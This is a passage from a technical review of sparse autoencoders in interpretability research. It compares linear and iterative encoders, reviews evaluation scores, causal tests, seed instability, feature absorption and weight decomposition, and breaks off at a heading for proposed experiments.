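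The main experiment then uses the dictionary of a trained SAE with three methods: the SAE's own encoder, FISTA starting from zero, and FISTA starting from the SAE's code. All three score roughly 0.15 to 0.4. Classical dictionary learning, which also uses FISTA, scores 0.75 to 0.95 until the number of features gets large. The paper concludes that the dictionary is the bottleneck.

The paper's appendices qualify this conclusion. The main experiment ran FISTA with a sparsity penalty 1,000 times the one used to train the SAEs. With a better penalty, FISTA on the SAE's dictionary outperformed the encoder for some SAEs with 5,000 features, scoring 0.4 against 0.25. That was still far below FISTA's score with the true dictionary.

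A bigger problem is how these SAEs were trained. When the data had 100 true features, 10 of them active, the ReLU and JumpReLU SAEs activated about 90% of their own features on each input. An encoder that activates nearly everything isn't selecting features and puts little pressure on the dictionary to find the true ones. SAEs on language models usually activate a few dozen features out of many thousands, so these results may be weak evidence about them.

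The TopK SAE, whose design forces it to be sparse, gave a different result. With 100 features, it learned good directions, with an average cosine of 0.93 to the true ones. But only about half of the features that its encoder activated were correct, and in an experiment of the same size its codes scored only about 0.35 to 0.45. Its dictionary did far better with another way of computing codes. When the researchers used it as the starting point for classical dictionary learning, the score began at 0.87, before any improvement to the directions. Here the weak part was the encoder. (The two scores come from separate experiments, so the size of the gap is approximate.)

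These results suggest that a stronger encoder helps little unless the dictionary is good. At 5,000 features, even the TopK SAE's directions were poor, and only 3% of the features it activated were correct.

Errors in the dictionary could still come from the linear encoder, because the encoder affects which directions the SAE learns. On the smaller problems, classical dictionary learning found better directions than the SAEs did from the same data, and the gap grew with more data. With 100 features, classical dictionary learning's score rose from about 0.5 to 0.98 as the number of training samples grew from 100 to 1,000. The SAEs improved little or not at all, even with 100,000 samples.

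A stronger encoder that still works in a single pass also does not fully solve the problem. In the small problem with three features in two dimensions, *Stop Probing, Start Coding* gives the encoder an extra layer of 256 units. The encoder became nearly perfect on the pairs of features it was trained on, but it got the unseen pair completely wrong, assigning every input to one of the training pairs. We saw earlier that a network with one hidden layer can read such features exactly, so this encoder probably had the capacity to do so, but it could fit the training data without learning the general rule.

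### Why a better solver can look better and be worse

Smith and *Stop Probing, Start Coding* both used an iterative method with an SAE's dictionary, but only Smith found a clear gain. This may be partly because his dictionaries were better. The studies also measured different things. Smith measured how well the reconstruction works inside the model, while the synthetic experiments measured whether the code is right.

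A small example shows how these can diverge. Suppose two true features have the directions $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$, but the SAE has learned directions that are 20 degrees off:

$$u_1=(0.94,-0.34),\qquad u_2=(-0.34,\,0.94)$$

Now suppose only the first true feature is active, at strength 1. Projecting the activation onto the learned directions gives 0.94 and −0.34. The ReLU sets the negative value to zero, which correctly leaves only the first learned feature active, although the reconstruction misses about 12% of the activation's squared length. An iterative method that may use both features can eliminate this error by setting their strengths to 1.23 and 0.45, but it then wrongly treats the second feature as active.

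Smith compared methods at equal sparsity, so his gains can't come merely from adding features. But if the feature directions are slightly wrong, exchanging one feature for another can improve the reconstruction without identifying the features more accurately. This matters most for weak activations, because the error left over from a strong feature with a slightly wrong direction can look like a weak feature.

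### Stronger encoders trained on real models

A fairer test of a stronger encoder lets it learn its own dictionary. O'Neill and colleagues ran this test on layer 9 of GPT-2 Small with 406 million tokens of web text. They trained an ordinary SAE, an SAE whose encoder was an MLP with one hidden layer of 8,448 units, and an iterative method called the locally competitive algorithm, in which overlapping features suppress each other. Each learned 16,896 features.

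To score interpretability, they took 500 random features from each method. GPT-4o wrote an explanation of each feature based on the ten tokens that activated it most strongly and the output tokens whose scores it raised or lowered most. A second copy of GPT-4o then used the explanation to predict which of at least ten new examples would activate the feature. The F1 score combines the share of predicted activations that were correct with the share of activating examples that were correctly predicted.

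| | Ordinary SAE | MLP encoder | Iterative method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction error (normalised) | 0.061 | 0.055 | 0.070 |
| Active features per token | 36 | 31 | 19 |
| Features that never fire | 11% | 22% | none |
| Median F1 score | about 0.6 | 0.83 | about 0.6 |

The MLP encoder had the lowest error with fewer active features than the SAE, and its features were much easier to explain. O'Neill and colleagues argue that this refutes the assumption that interpretability needs a simple encoder. At least for this layer and this score, it does count strongly against that assumption. They don't know why the MLP encoder did so much better. (The significance test they report has an error somewhere. Its statistic is 1,856, but with one score for each of 1,500 features, a Kruskal–Wallis test can't give more than 1,499.)

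The result for the iterative method is much weaker evidence. O'Neill and colleagues say that they had not optimised the method for an experiment of this size, and that poor training probably explains its low score. The count of 19 active features also depends on ignoring values below a cutoff, since none of the feature strengths were exactly zero. We can't conclude from this comparison that iterative coding is less interpretable than an MLP encoder, or that it is no more interpretable than an SAE.

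The explanations are also based on each feature's strongest activations, where Smith's two methods already agreed. O'Neill and colleagues recommend sampling weaker activations too. Until someone does, we can't use this kind of score to tell whether the weakly active features a stronger encoder finds are real.

#### Probing Gemma

*Stop Probing, Start Coding* compares encoders on language models by training a logistic classifier on their codes. Each method learned a dictionary of 16,384 features on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, and the classifier then sorted texts in eight datasets by properties such as profession, sentiment or programming language. Mean accuracy was 95.79% with iterative coding, 94.63% with a TopK SAE, and 95.62% with the raw activations.

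Iterative coding beat the SAE on all eight datasets, by 1.2 percentage points on average, reducing errors from about 54 to 42 per thousand texts. Its lead over raw activations was under two errors per thousand, and raw activations did better on two of the datasets. On the much smaller Pythia-70M, iterative coding scored 92.38%, while the SAE and raw activations both scored 92.21%.

These figures show that iterative coding is practical with a dictionary of this size and keeps more of the information that these classifiers need. The iterative method changed both the dictionary and the encoder, so the figures don't show which one makes the difference. The test texts also resembled the training texts. Based on the synthetic experiments, iterative coding should have its largest advantage on unfamiliar combinations of features, but according to the paper no public benchmark tests this for natural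 language.

#### Matching pursuit and iterative thresholding

Other designs build the repeated steps into the SAE itself. The matching-pursuit SAE, or MP-SAE (Costa et al., 2025), runs matching pursuit as its encoder and trains the dictionary through all the steps. It tends to choose broad features first and add detail in later steps, which suits concepts that form a hierarchy.

Like plain matching pursuit, it never revises an earlier choice, which distorts the strengths. Suppose two features have an overlap of 0.4 and strengths of 1 and 0.5. Matching pursuit assigns the first feature a strength of $1+0.4\times0.5=1.2$, because part of the second feature lies along the first. It then assigns the second feature 0.42 instead of 0.5.

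Enrico Vompa's IHT-SAE, from *High-probability guarantees for linear accessibility in feature superposition*, can revise its choices. IHT stands for iterative hard thresholding. The encoder starts with an ordinary TopK code and repeats the update

$$f \leftarrow \mathrm{TopK}\big(f+\eta_n D^{\top}(x-b-Df)\big)$$

where training sets the step size $\eta_n$ for each round, and any negative values that remain become zero. It adjusts all strengths together and then keeps the $k$ largest, so a feature can drop out and return. The number of rounds is also independent of the number of features, whereas matching pursuit needs one round for each feature it adds.

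Vompa tested both designs on a middle layer of the language model Qwen3-4B, using simple short stories, and on the image model CLIP, using photographs of pets. Every SAE could use 32 features at a time. The table shows how much of the activations' variance the reconstruction explains, and how much the model's loss increases when the reconstruction replaces the activation.

| Encoder | CLIP: variance explained | CLIP: loss increase | Qwen: variance explained | Qwen: loss increase |
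|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK, single step | 0.700 | 0.056 | 0.9989 | 0.100 |
| IHT, 4 rounds | 0.751 | 0.029 | 0.9989 | 0.098 |
| IHT, 8 rounds | 0.758 | 0.023 | 0.9989 | 0.125 |
| IHT, 16 rounds | 0.758 | 0.026 | 0.9988 | 0.132 |
| MP, 32 rounds | 0.762 | 0.020 | 0.9990 | 0.041 |

On CLIP, every iterative encoder cut the damage to the model's loss by about half or more. On Qwen, MP-SAE cut it by nearly 60%, whereas IHT barely reduced it with 4 rounds and increased it with 8 or 16. The IHT encoder with 16 rounds and the MP encoder with 32 need the same amount of computation, so computation doesn't explain the difference.

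Vompa attributes this to language models having a few very strong features followed by much weaker ones. Matching pursuit does well here because it removes the strongest features first, before they can distort the reading of the rest. In CLIP, the strengths are more even, which narrows the gap between the methods. This is plausible, but the evidence comes from the strengths that the SAEs assigned, and a method that subtracts the largest contribution first will tend to produce a steep decline in strength whatever the network contains. Each SAE also trained on about 10 million activations, compared with the 8 billion that Bricken and colleagues used. The work is still a useful warning against treating encoder strength as a single scale on which more steps are always better.

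### Every encoder favours some kinds of concept

The contrast between Qwen and CLIP illustrates the more general argument in *Projecting Assumptions* (Hindupur et al.) that an encoder's structure determines which concepts the SAE can find. Choosing an encoder therefore means making an assumption about what concepts look like.

In a ReLU encoder, each feature is active on one side of a flat boundary, where the inner product of the activation and the feature's encoder direction exceeds a threshold. A single feature therefore can't isolate a concept that occupies a bounded region surrounded by other activations, so the SAE has to miss the concept, merge it with its surroundings or split it among several features.

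In a TopK encoder without biases, doubling an activation doubles all the inner products and leaves their order unchanged, so the same features stay active. Such an encoder can't separate two concepts that differ only in magnitude along the same direction. Using TopK also assumes that every token has about the same number of features. With $k=32$, a token with 60 features loses at least 28 of them, and a token with 5 can be given up to 27 that aren't present.

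Iterative methods also make assumptions, so ISTA and matching pursuit don't give a neutral list of what an activation contains. The penalty in ISTA favours codes with a small total strength, and matching pursuit favours codes in which a few features account for most of the activation.

All of these encoders also treat each activation separately. Mencattini, Nikolaou and colleagues (2026), in *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts*, study the effect of this on image models, which divide a picture into patches and compute an activation for each one. The SAE's loss is a sum over patches, so shuffling the patches along with their codes leaves it unchanged. The loss therefore does not favour a feature that covers a whole lawn over one that covers scattered pieces of it. In statistical terms, the loss treats the features of neighbouring patches as independent.

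The activations themselves contradict this assumption. Mencattini and colleagues found that a patch's true neighbours predict its activation better than the same number of random patches from the same image. They therefore split each patch's code into a smooth part $s_i$, which neighbours should share, and a local part $r_i$ for edges and small objects. Their Spatial-SAE adds a term to the loss that contains

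$$\frac{\mu}{2}\sum_{\{i,j\}} w_{ij}\Big(\|s_i-s_j\|^2-\|r_i-r_j\|^2\Big)$$

where the sum covers pairs of neighbouring patches, $w_{ij}$ is the weight of each pair and $\mu$ sets the importance of the whole term. It penalises differences between the smooth parts and rewards differences between the local parts. (A further penalty stops the local parts from growing without limit.)

On synthetic data with known concepts, a stronger encoder improved recovery in 288 of 300 settings. On DINOv2, a widely used image model, the features matched whole objects and regions more closely under all four sparsity rules tested. The reconstructions got worse, mostly in fine detail, so ranking these SAEs by reconstruction error would have put the less interpretable ones first.

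Spatial-SAE strengthens the encoder in a different way from MP-SAE, by also using information from neighbouring activations. The 2023 worry applies less to this change, because a transformer's attention heads also combine information from many positions. According to Mencattini and colleagues, Lubana and colleagues (2026) make a similar complaint about language models, that SAEs ignore the order of the tokens.

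### What the scores leave out

None of the scores in these comparisons measures whether the network uses the features. Reconstruction error is the clearest example. In the first toy plane, two equally sparse codes rebuilt the activation $(1,1)$ without error, but feature 1 is present in only one of them.

Loss recovered looks more promising, because it involves running the rest of the network. But the network receives only the reconstructed activation and never the code behind it. The two codes for $(1,1)$ give the same activation, so they lead to exactly the same output and the same score. When MP-SAE preserves Qwen's predictions better than TopK does, we learn that its sum retains more of what the later layers need. We don't learn that those layers divide the sum into the same parts. (Variance explained is a poor guide even to the model's loss. It was almost identical for all the encoders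 on Qwen, though the worst of them did three times as much damage as the best.)

Interpretability scores measure whether someone can predict when a feature fires. In O'Neill and colleagues' test, the explainer was given the output tokens that a feature makes more likely, but the score depended only on predicting activations. Bricken and colleagues had already shown, using an SAE on a random network, that features can score well on an automated test even when the network has learned nothing. The MLP encoder's score of 0.83 is evidence that its features are readable, but it doesn't answer the worry from 2023, because a feature can make sense to us and play no role in the network.

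As with any probe, a classifier can sort texts by profession from an SAE's code even if the later layers of the model don't use that information, so probing accuracy alone doesn't show what the model uses.

Suppose a network uses a feature that an SAE has found in one of its layers, and we change only the weights after that layer so that nothing there responds to the feature's direction. The layer's activations stay the same, and so do the SAE's codes, its reconstruction error, its probing accuracy and the texts on which the feature fires. Because all of these are the same whether the network uses the feature or ignores it, a researcher has to change the feature and see whether the output changes to tell the two networks apart.

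## Whether a feature that can be read is a feature that is used

The two usual ways of changing a feature are ablation, which removes it from the activation, and steering, which adds more of it.

### Removing a feature and adding more of it

Cunningham and colleagues moved a model's activations along SAE features and along other directions, such as the principal components (the directions along which activations vary most). Moving them along SAE features changed the model's output more. SAEs therefore find directions that matter more to the network than some obvious alternatives.

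However, an ablation can mislead when the encoder misreads the activation. In the first toy plane, where the activation $(0.8,0.6)$ contains only feature 2, an encoder that reads along the feature directions also reports feature 1 at 0.8. Ablating "feature 1" then subtracts $(0.8,0)$ and leaves $(0,0.6)$, which cuts the reading of feature 2 from 1 to 0.36. If the output depends on feature 2, it will change a lot, and a researcher who looks only at the size of the change will conclude that the network uses feature 1. The kind of change therefore matters as well as its size. Removing a feature for Arabic script should make Arabic text less likely, and a large change of some other kind would suggest that the ablation had removed part of a neighbouring feature.

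Steering has a different weakness. When Templeton and colleagues set a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge to ten times its highest normal value, Claude 3 Sonnet began to describe itself as the bridge. This closely fits the feature's meaning and is good evidence that later layers respond to the direction. It is weaker evidence about what those layers do with the feature at ordinary strengths, because the activation was far outside the range that ordinary text produces.

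### Sparse feature circuits

Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, went beyond single features and asked which ones a model needs for a whole task. They trained SAEs on the attention outputs, MLP outputs and residual stream of every layer of Pythia-70M. Each activation then splits exactly into two parts,

$$x=\hat x+\epsilon(x)$$

where $\hat x$ is the SAE's reconstruction and $\epsilon(x)$ is the error. Because the error stays in the sum, the model still computes what it did before, and Marks and colleagues can treat each feature strength as a step in that computation.

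One of their tasks is to choose a verb that agrees with its subject. To test a feature, they take two inputs, such as "The teacher" and "The teachers", and run the model on the first with the feature set to its value on the second. The indirect effect is the resulting shift in the model's preference between "is" and "are". Running the model once for every feature would take too long, so they estimate each effect by multiplying the slope of the preference with respect to the feature by the change in the feature's value. In the earliest layers a single slope underestimates the effect, so they average the slope over ten points between the two values.

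The researchers kept the features with the largest effects as the circuit and set everything else to its average value. Fewer than 100 nodes preserved most of the model's performance on the task, while about 1,500 neurons were needed to preserve half of it. In the opposite test, ablating only a few features from the circuit destroyed the performance, even with all the error terms left in place. Doing the same damage with neurons required ablating hundreds of them.

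The circuits also make sense as algorithms. In sentences such as "The athlete that the managers like", some features detect whether the main subject is singular or plural, others detect the boundary of the clause that follows it, and others promote verbs of the right form. A human could have guessed most of this. But the annotated circuit, with 86 nodes, accounted for only 21% of the model's performance, so the explanation in words is less complete than the larger circuits behind the main results.

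Marks and colleagues acknowledge that SAE errors complicate the comparison with neurons. Some nodes in the circuits are SAE errors, and a single error node can hold far more information than a neuron. Performance fell severely when they removed the error nodes from the residual stream, and less when they removed those for the attention and MLP outputs. So the features carry much of the computation, but a good deal of it passes through the part of the activation that the SAEs fail to explain.

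A second experiment tests whether a person's interpretation of a feature predicts the effect of removing it. Marks and colleagues trained a classifier to tell professors from nurses, using biographies in which gender perfectly predicted profession. On balanced data, it identified profession correctly only 61.9% of the time, because it had mostly learned gender. They then looked through the features the classifier relied on and ablated those that seemed irrelevant to profession. Accuracy rose to 88.5%, and to 93.1% after retraining, which matches the 93.0% of a classifier trained on balanced data. Ablating neurons instead of features gave 75.5%. This is some of the best evidence for use, since the researchers predicted the effect of removing the features from what the features appeared to mean.

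### Training an SAE on the model's output

Circuits test features after training. Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*, put the test into the training itself. Their SAE passes its reconstruction through the rest of the frozen model and tries to keep the output the same, instead of matching the activation. The loss is

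$$\mathrm{KL}(\hat y, y)+\phi\,\|f\|_1$$

where $y$ is the model's usual prediction, $\hat y$ is its prediction with the SAE inserted, and the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far apart the two are. The encoder is still linear, so the comparison changes what the SAE aims at and leaves its means of reading alone.

Braun and colleagues worried that such an SAE might preserve the model's output while changing the path the computation takes through the later layers. They therefore trained a third version to also reproduce the activations of all later layers. The table compares three SAEs on layer 6 of GPT-2 Small that degrade the model's predictions by similar amounts.

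| Training target | Active features per token | Features in use | Increase in prediction loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| The activation itself | 69 | 26,000 | 0.145 |
| The output | 28 | 22,000 | 0.144 |
| The output and later layers | 37 | 15,000 | 0.125 |

The ordinary SAE needs about two and a half times as many active features as the one trained on the output. Much of its code probably describes details of the activation that hardly affect the prediction. All three encoders are linear, so a linear encoder evidently does not restrict an SAE to the features that matter to the prediction.

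The fear about other paths was also justified. With the SAE trained only on the output, the activations in later layers were much further from their usual values. Two such SAEs trained from different random seeds also learned quite different features, which means that many different sets of features can produce the same output. Adding the later layers to the loss fixed most of this. This third type of SAE learned similar features from different seeds, and many of them resembled the ordinary SAE's features, though one group pointed in very different directions.

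Features from the ordinary dictionary that also appear when an SAE has to match the whole later computation are more likely to be used by the network than features that only help with reconstruction. The network may still compute with other units, because the test checks only that the sum of the features works.

### Causal tests that near-random features pass

A success rate in a causal test means little unless we know how well a poor dictionary would do. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) made this comparison in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* by training SAEs on Gemma-2-2B while keeping some part of each SAE at or near its random starting values. They then ran a test called RAVEL, which takes a sentence about Paris and replaces the strengths of some SAE features with those from a sentence about Tokyo. A good edit changes one fact and leaves others alone, so that the model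 places Paris in Japan but still says that people there speak French.

| SAE | RAVEL score |
|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.72–0.74 |
| Feature directions kept close to random | up to 0.78 |
| Feature directions fixed at random | 0.57–0.62 |
| Reading directions fixed at random | 0.63 |

The result in the second row is less damaging than it looks, because "close to random" understates how much these features could learn. Their directions had to keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with their starting values, which allows a turn of about 37 degrees. A direction that starts perpendicular to a useful target can therefore turn until its cosine with the target is 0.6. That is a large change in a space of 2,304 dimensions, where two random directions typically have a cosine of about 0.02.

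The fixed directions are not trained at all, and using them lowers the score by between a sixth and a quarter, which still leaves it high. The score probably stays high partly because RAVEL trains a mask to choose which features to swap. The SAE has 73,728 features, 32 for every dimension, and with that many available, the mask can combine directions that mean little individually into a useful edit.

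Korznikov and colleagues present this as a criticism of the tests, and don't conclude that SAEs fail. It especially weakens causal evidence from tests that search a large dictionary for whatever combination of features produces the desired effect. Marks and colleagues also selected from a large dictionary, and they compared it with neurons, a weaker control than an equally large dictionary of random directions. Their classifier experiment is less vulnerable to this criticism because a person chose the features by what they meant.

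### Features in networks that have learned nothing

Bricken and colleagues found easily described features in a one-layer transformer with random weights. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) later repeated the comparison between trained and random models on deeper transformers in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. They trained TopK SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on copies of those models with random weights, then used a language model to score how well each feature could be explained.

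In many settings the random networks' features scored about as well as the trained networks', though the gap was larger in the smallest models. As a control, Heap and colleagues also gave a trained model meaningless inputs, using a new random vector for each occurrence of a token. Scores fell to near chance, so they do depend on some kind of structure.

That structure can come from the text. Suppose the input to a layer is a sum of sparse features, $x=Dz$, and the layer multiplies it by a random matrix $W$. The result is

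$$Wx=(WD)z$$

The layer changes the directions but leaves the code $z$ unchanged, so an SAE on the output can find the same features of the text as before, even though the layer is untrained. Nonlinear layers complicate this, but Heap and colleagues found in toy models that a random MLP may preserve the sparse structure or even make it more pronounced.

The defence of SAEs is that they find more in trained networks than in random ones. Heap and colleagues measured how widely each feature's activity spreads over different tokens. In the trained model, features became less tied to single tokens in later layers, as you would expect if they represented more abstract properties. In the random models, they mostly stayed tied to one or a few tokens. Heap and colleagues say their result doesn't mean SAEs miss what the network has learned. But a feature that fires on one token could come from either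 kind of network.

### Different runs and different features

If SAEs found the features a network uses, we might expect two SAEs trained on the same activations to learn the same features. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained pairs of SAEs that differed only in their random starting weights. They matched the features of the two SAEs one to one and counted a match as shared if both the reading directions and the feature directions had a cosine of at least 0.7. On an MLP layer of Pythia-160M, the SAEs shared 42% of their 32,768 features. On Llama 3 8B, SAEs with 131,000 features shared only 30%.

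One possible reply is that the network has more features than the SAE has room for and each run finds a different part of the full list, but these parts don't appear to be random picks. If Pythia's layer had about 78,000 features and each run picked 32,768 of them at random, two runs would share 42%. Paulo and Belrose trained nine SAEs, so the chance that a feature found in one run is missing from the other eight would be $0.58^8$, or about 1%. In fact, about 35% of features appeared in only one run.

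So features aren't equally likely to turn up. Some appear in nearly every run, while many hardly ever appear twice. The reply still holds if the rare features come from a very long list of real features that are each seldom found. But many of them may instead be arbitrary ways of dividing up the activation. Paulo and Belrose found that features shared by more runs are easier to explain on average, but some features found in only one run also had excellent explanations, so we can't use interpretability to tell which explanation is right.

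The disagreement also depends on the SAE. ReLU SAEs agreed more than TopK SAEs did, and earlier work on GPT-2 with smaller ReLU SAEs had found over 90% of features in common. Longer training increased the overlap, while larger dictionaries reduced it. Some of the instability therefore comes from training, and better methods could reduce it. The loss also has many local minima, as in classical dictionary learning, so replacing the linear encoder with an iterative method wouldn't remove them.

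Two linear encoders can read different lists of features from the same layer. Both lists may contain features that the network could read, but neither can be the complete list of those it uses. This weakens the 2023 argument's strong conclusion, that the SAE's features are the ones the network uses.

### Larger dictionaries and the units they contain

Dictionary size raises a similar problem. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) asked whether SAEs converge on units that are complete and cannot be divided further. They first moved features from larger SAEs into smaller ones. A feature that improves the reconstruction carries information the smaller SAE had missed, while one that worsens it carries information the smaller SAE already covered.

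Both kinds occurred. For example, an SAE with 1,536 features on GPT-2 Small had a feature for the phrase "make sure" with no close counterpart in an SAE with 768 features. The smaller SAE's reconstruction was unusually bad on tokens where this feature was active.

To look for parts inside the features, they then trained a second SAE, a meta-SAE, to rebuild each of a large SAE's 49,152 feature directions from a few of 2,304 simpler ones. The direction for Albert Einstein split into parts for scientists, famous people, Germany and a few others, including words starting with a capital E. Given descriptions of a feature's parts, a language model picked the right feature out of five 73% of the time, compared with 20% by chance.

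The sparsity penalty explains why an SAE might learn such compounds. Suppose a network represents "blue" and "square" with perpendicular directions of length 1. A blue square, with both features at strength 1, incurs a penalty of $2\lambda$ in an SAE that keeps them separate. An SAE with a single feature along the diagonal can represent it at strength $\sqrt2$, for a penalty of about $1.41\lambda$. An SAE with a large enough dictionary can therefore lower its loss by learning a feature for every combination, even if the network uses only the colour and the shape.

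A defender of SAEs can easily accept the first result, since a small dictionary that misses some features needs to be larger, but the features it already has may still be right. The second result is more serious, but the network can still use a compound direction as a unit, as it does if a later neuron fires only when "scientist", "Germany" and "famous" are all strong. The meta-SAE also explained only 55% of the variance in the feature directions, so the Einstein direction may contain something that none of its parts do. Leask and colleagues worked with two language models and left out the largest SAEs. They recommend choosing the dictionary size to suit the task, which is sensible for producing a useful description but means giving up on finding a single correct list of features.

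### Absorption and the wrong sparsity

Sparsity can distort even a feature that the network certainly represents. Chanin and colleagues call one such distortion "feature absorption". Paulo and Belrose give the example of an SAE that has a general feature for words starting with L and a specific one for the word "lion". The general feature fails to fire on "lion", even though the word starts with L.

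A linear encoder can produce this error without any trouble. Let $d_L$ and $d_{\text{lion}}$ be perpendicular directions of length 1, and let "lion" activate both at strength 1. The SAE can learn these reading and feature directions:

| SAE feature | Reading direction | Feature direction |
|---|---|---|
| Starts with L | $d_L-d_{\text{lion}}$ | $d_L$ |
| Lion | $\sqrt2\,d_{\text{lion}}$ | $(d_L+d_{\text{lion}})/\sqrt2$ |

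On another word starting with L, the first feature has activation 1 and the second has activation 0. On "lion", the first has activation 0 and the second has activation $\sqrt2$, which reconstructs $d_L+d_{\text{lion}}$ exactly with a sparser code than the true one. But a neuron in the next layer that reads along $d_L$ still receives a 1 on "lion", so the network detects the initial L even though the SAE's first feature is off.

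*Sparse but Wrong* (2025), by Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, examines related errors caused by setting the wrong level of sparsity. For example, suppose two perpendicular features A and B each have strength 1 when active, and that A alone, B alone and both together are equally common. An SAE with room for two features, but allowed to use only one at a time, can't represent the third case properly. With the correct directions, its average squared error is 0.33. Turning B's direction 32 degrees towards A reduces the error to 0.13, so training pushes the SAE towards the mixed feature. If the SAE may use two features at a time, the correct directions give no error.

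The training objective causes such errors, and the linear encoder only implements them. This is a partial defence of SAEs, since a better objective could avoid the errors. Matryoshka SAEs, for instance, train small dictionaries nested inside larger ones, so that general features have to work without specific ones. The absorbed L direction is also still present in the "lion" feature, and a researcher who knows about absorption can look for it there.

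Even with the right sparsity, an SAE can reconstruct its input well using mostly features that are not in the data. Korznikov and colleagues tested four SAE designs on synthetic data with 3,200 features in 100 dimensions, giving each the correct number of active features, 20. When all features were equally common, a TopK SAE recovered 99.9% of them, while the other three designs recovered almost none. When some features were much rarer than others, as in real text, TopK recovered only 43%. The other three recovered 7–9% but still explained about 71% of the variance.

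### What the network uses and the SAE misses

The strong conclusion can also fail in the other direction, if the network uses something that never appears in the SAE's code. Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, studied what SAEs leave out in two Gemma models and Llama 3.1 8B. They fitted a linear map from the activation to the SAE's error, which divides the error into two parts:

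$$x-\hat x=Bx+n(x)$$

Here $Bx$ is the linear error, the part that the map predicts, and $n(x)$ is the nonlinear error that remains.

Missing features would show up mainly in the linear part of the error. If the dictionary lacks a feature with direction $d$, and some reading direction $r$ detects it, then the error contains roughly $d\,(r\cdot x)$, which is a linear function of $x$. The linear map from $x$ to the error predicted between 15% and 72% of the error's variance, depending on the SAE. Larger dictionaries had less linear error, as expected if they learn more of the missing features. But in the middle layers, nonlinear error barely changed with dictionary size at fixed sparsity. If that trend continues, making SAEs larger won't remove this error.

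Engels and colleagues then inserted the two kinds of error into the model, and each raised the prediction loss in proportion to its size. The model is therefore sensitive to the nonlinear error as well as to features that a larger SAE would find. New SAEs trained on the nonlinear error reconstructed their inputs less well and produced less interpretable features than SAEs trained on the linear error.

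This is weaker evidence of missed features than it may seem, because the error includes the SAE's own mistakes. If the encoder wrongly activates a feature, the reconstruction contains a direction that was never in the activation, and the error contains the same direction with the opposite sign. Putting the reconstruction into the model would then do harm even if nothing useful was missing. Engels and colleagues discuss other studies that had raised the concern that SAE errors do more damage than random changes of the same size. The difference vanished when the comparison used changes pointing from one real activation towards another.

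Attempts to reduce the nonlinear error bear on the dispute over encoders. Gradient pursuit, the iterative method that Lewis Smith had used with trained dictionaries, reduced it only very slightly. Adding a linear function of the outputs of SAEs from earlier in the network reduced it more. So at least with these dictionaries, the main problem isn't that a linear encoder picks the wrong features. The unexplained content could be missing from the dictionary, or it may not take the form of sparse features at all.

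### The case against looking only at activations

That last possibility leads to a third position, that both sides of the dispute are using the wrong kind of method. In *Activation space interpretability may be doomed* (2025), Bilal Chughtai and Lucius Bushnaq argue that methods which decompose activations are likely to find features of the activations, which describe their statistical structure, rather than the features that the model's computations use. If so, choosing between a linear encoder and an iterative one only changes which statistical description we get.

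The argument is strongest when two features always occur together. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that no method based only on reconstruction can reliably separate such features without further assumptions. Suppose features A and B always have equal strength in the SAE's training data. One network has two later neurons, one that reads A and one that reads B. A second network produces the same activations but has a single later neuron that reads the sum of A and B. Only the first network would respond differently to a text with A alone than to a text with B alone. Since the activations are the same, an SAE, matching pursuit or any future encoder would assign both networks the same features.

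Braun and colleagues point out that an SAE with a large enough dictionary could give every data point its own feature. The code would be as sparse as possible but would reveal nothing about how the network works.

Lewis Smith raises a more basic doubt in *The 'strong' feature hypothesis could be wrong* (2024). As Engels and colleagues report his argument, the evidence supports only the weak hypothesis that some of a network's features have linear representations. Explaining the whole network by listing its features requires the much stronger hypothesis that all of its computation works this way. In the 1970s, Daniel Dennett described a chess program that, according to an observer, thought it should get its queen out early. The description was useful and accurate, but nothing in the program represented that rule. The habit came from many parts working together. A language model may have similar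 habits that no direction in its activations represents and no encoder could find.

#### Decomposing the weights

Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues have proposed decomposing the network's weights instead. In attribution-based parameter decomposition, which they introduced in 2025, the weights have to equal a sum of components:

$$W=\sum_c P_c$$

Training looks for components that are as simple as possible, and arranges them so that the network needs only a few on any one input. If a component has the simplest form, $P_c=u_cv_c^\top$, then its effect on an activation is

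$$P_cx=u_c\,(v_c\cdot x)$$

The vector $v_c$ is a reading direction, like a row of an SAE's encoder, but it comes from the network's own weights. Finding it would show directly what one layer reads, so we would not have to infer this from the resemblance between an SAE and an MLP.

Weights don't solve the problem of co-occurring features by themselves. Suppose a layer writes $u_1$ when it reads A and $u_2$ when it reads B, so that $W=u_1d_A^\top+u_2d_B^\top$. The same matrix is also

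$$W=\tfrac12(u_1+u_2)(d_A+d_B)^\top+\tfrac12(u_1-u_2)(d_A-d_B)^\top$$

If A and B always have equal strength and their directions are perpendicular with length 1, the second component is never active. A method that favors few active components will therefore produce this version, and like the SAE it will treat A and B as one unit. But the components have to add up to the weights, so the decomposition still includes the inactive one. That component shows that the layer would respond to a difference between A and B if one occurred, which an SAE trained on the same data cannot reveal.

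This is an advantage, but the method has its own difficulties. A large model has far more weights than one layer has activations, and researchers first demonstrated it on toy models whose mechanisms they already knew. The method also assumes that networks work through simple, rarely active components, much as an SAE assumes sparsity.

The third position also proves less against SAEs than their critics sometimes suggest. It rules out identifying the units of computation from activations alone, but researchers who ablate a feature are using more than activations. Marks and colleagues found their candidates with an SAE, then ran the rest of the network to see which ones it relied on. That procedure can confirm that the network depends on a feature for a particular task, but not that the dictionary contained the right candidates. The results on seeds, dictionary size and absorption all give reasons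 to doubt that it did.

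## Experiments that would decide the question

Settling the dispute over encoders requires experiments for which the two sides predict different results. Here, the "linear view" is the 2023 premise that a network reads features no better than an SAE's encoder does. The "iterative view" is the claim that the network's layers together read features that such an encoder misses. No published study seems to have run any of the following five tests in full. The designs are inferences from the results so far, though parts of several come from named studies.

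### Test 1: shrink a network whose features are known

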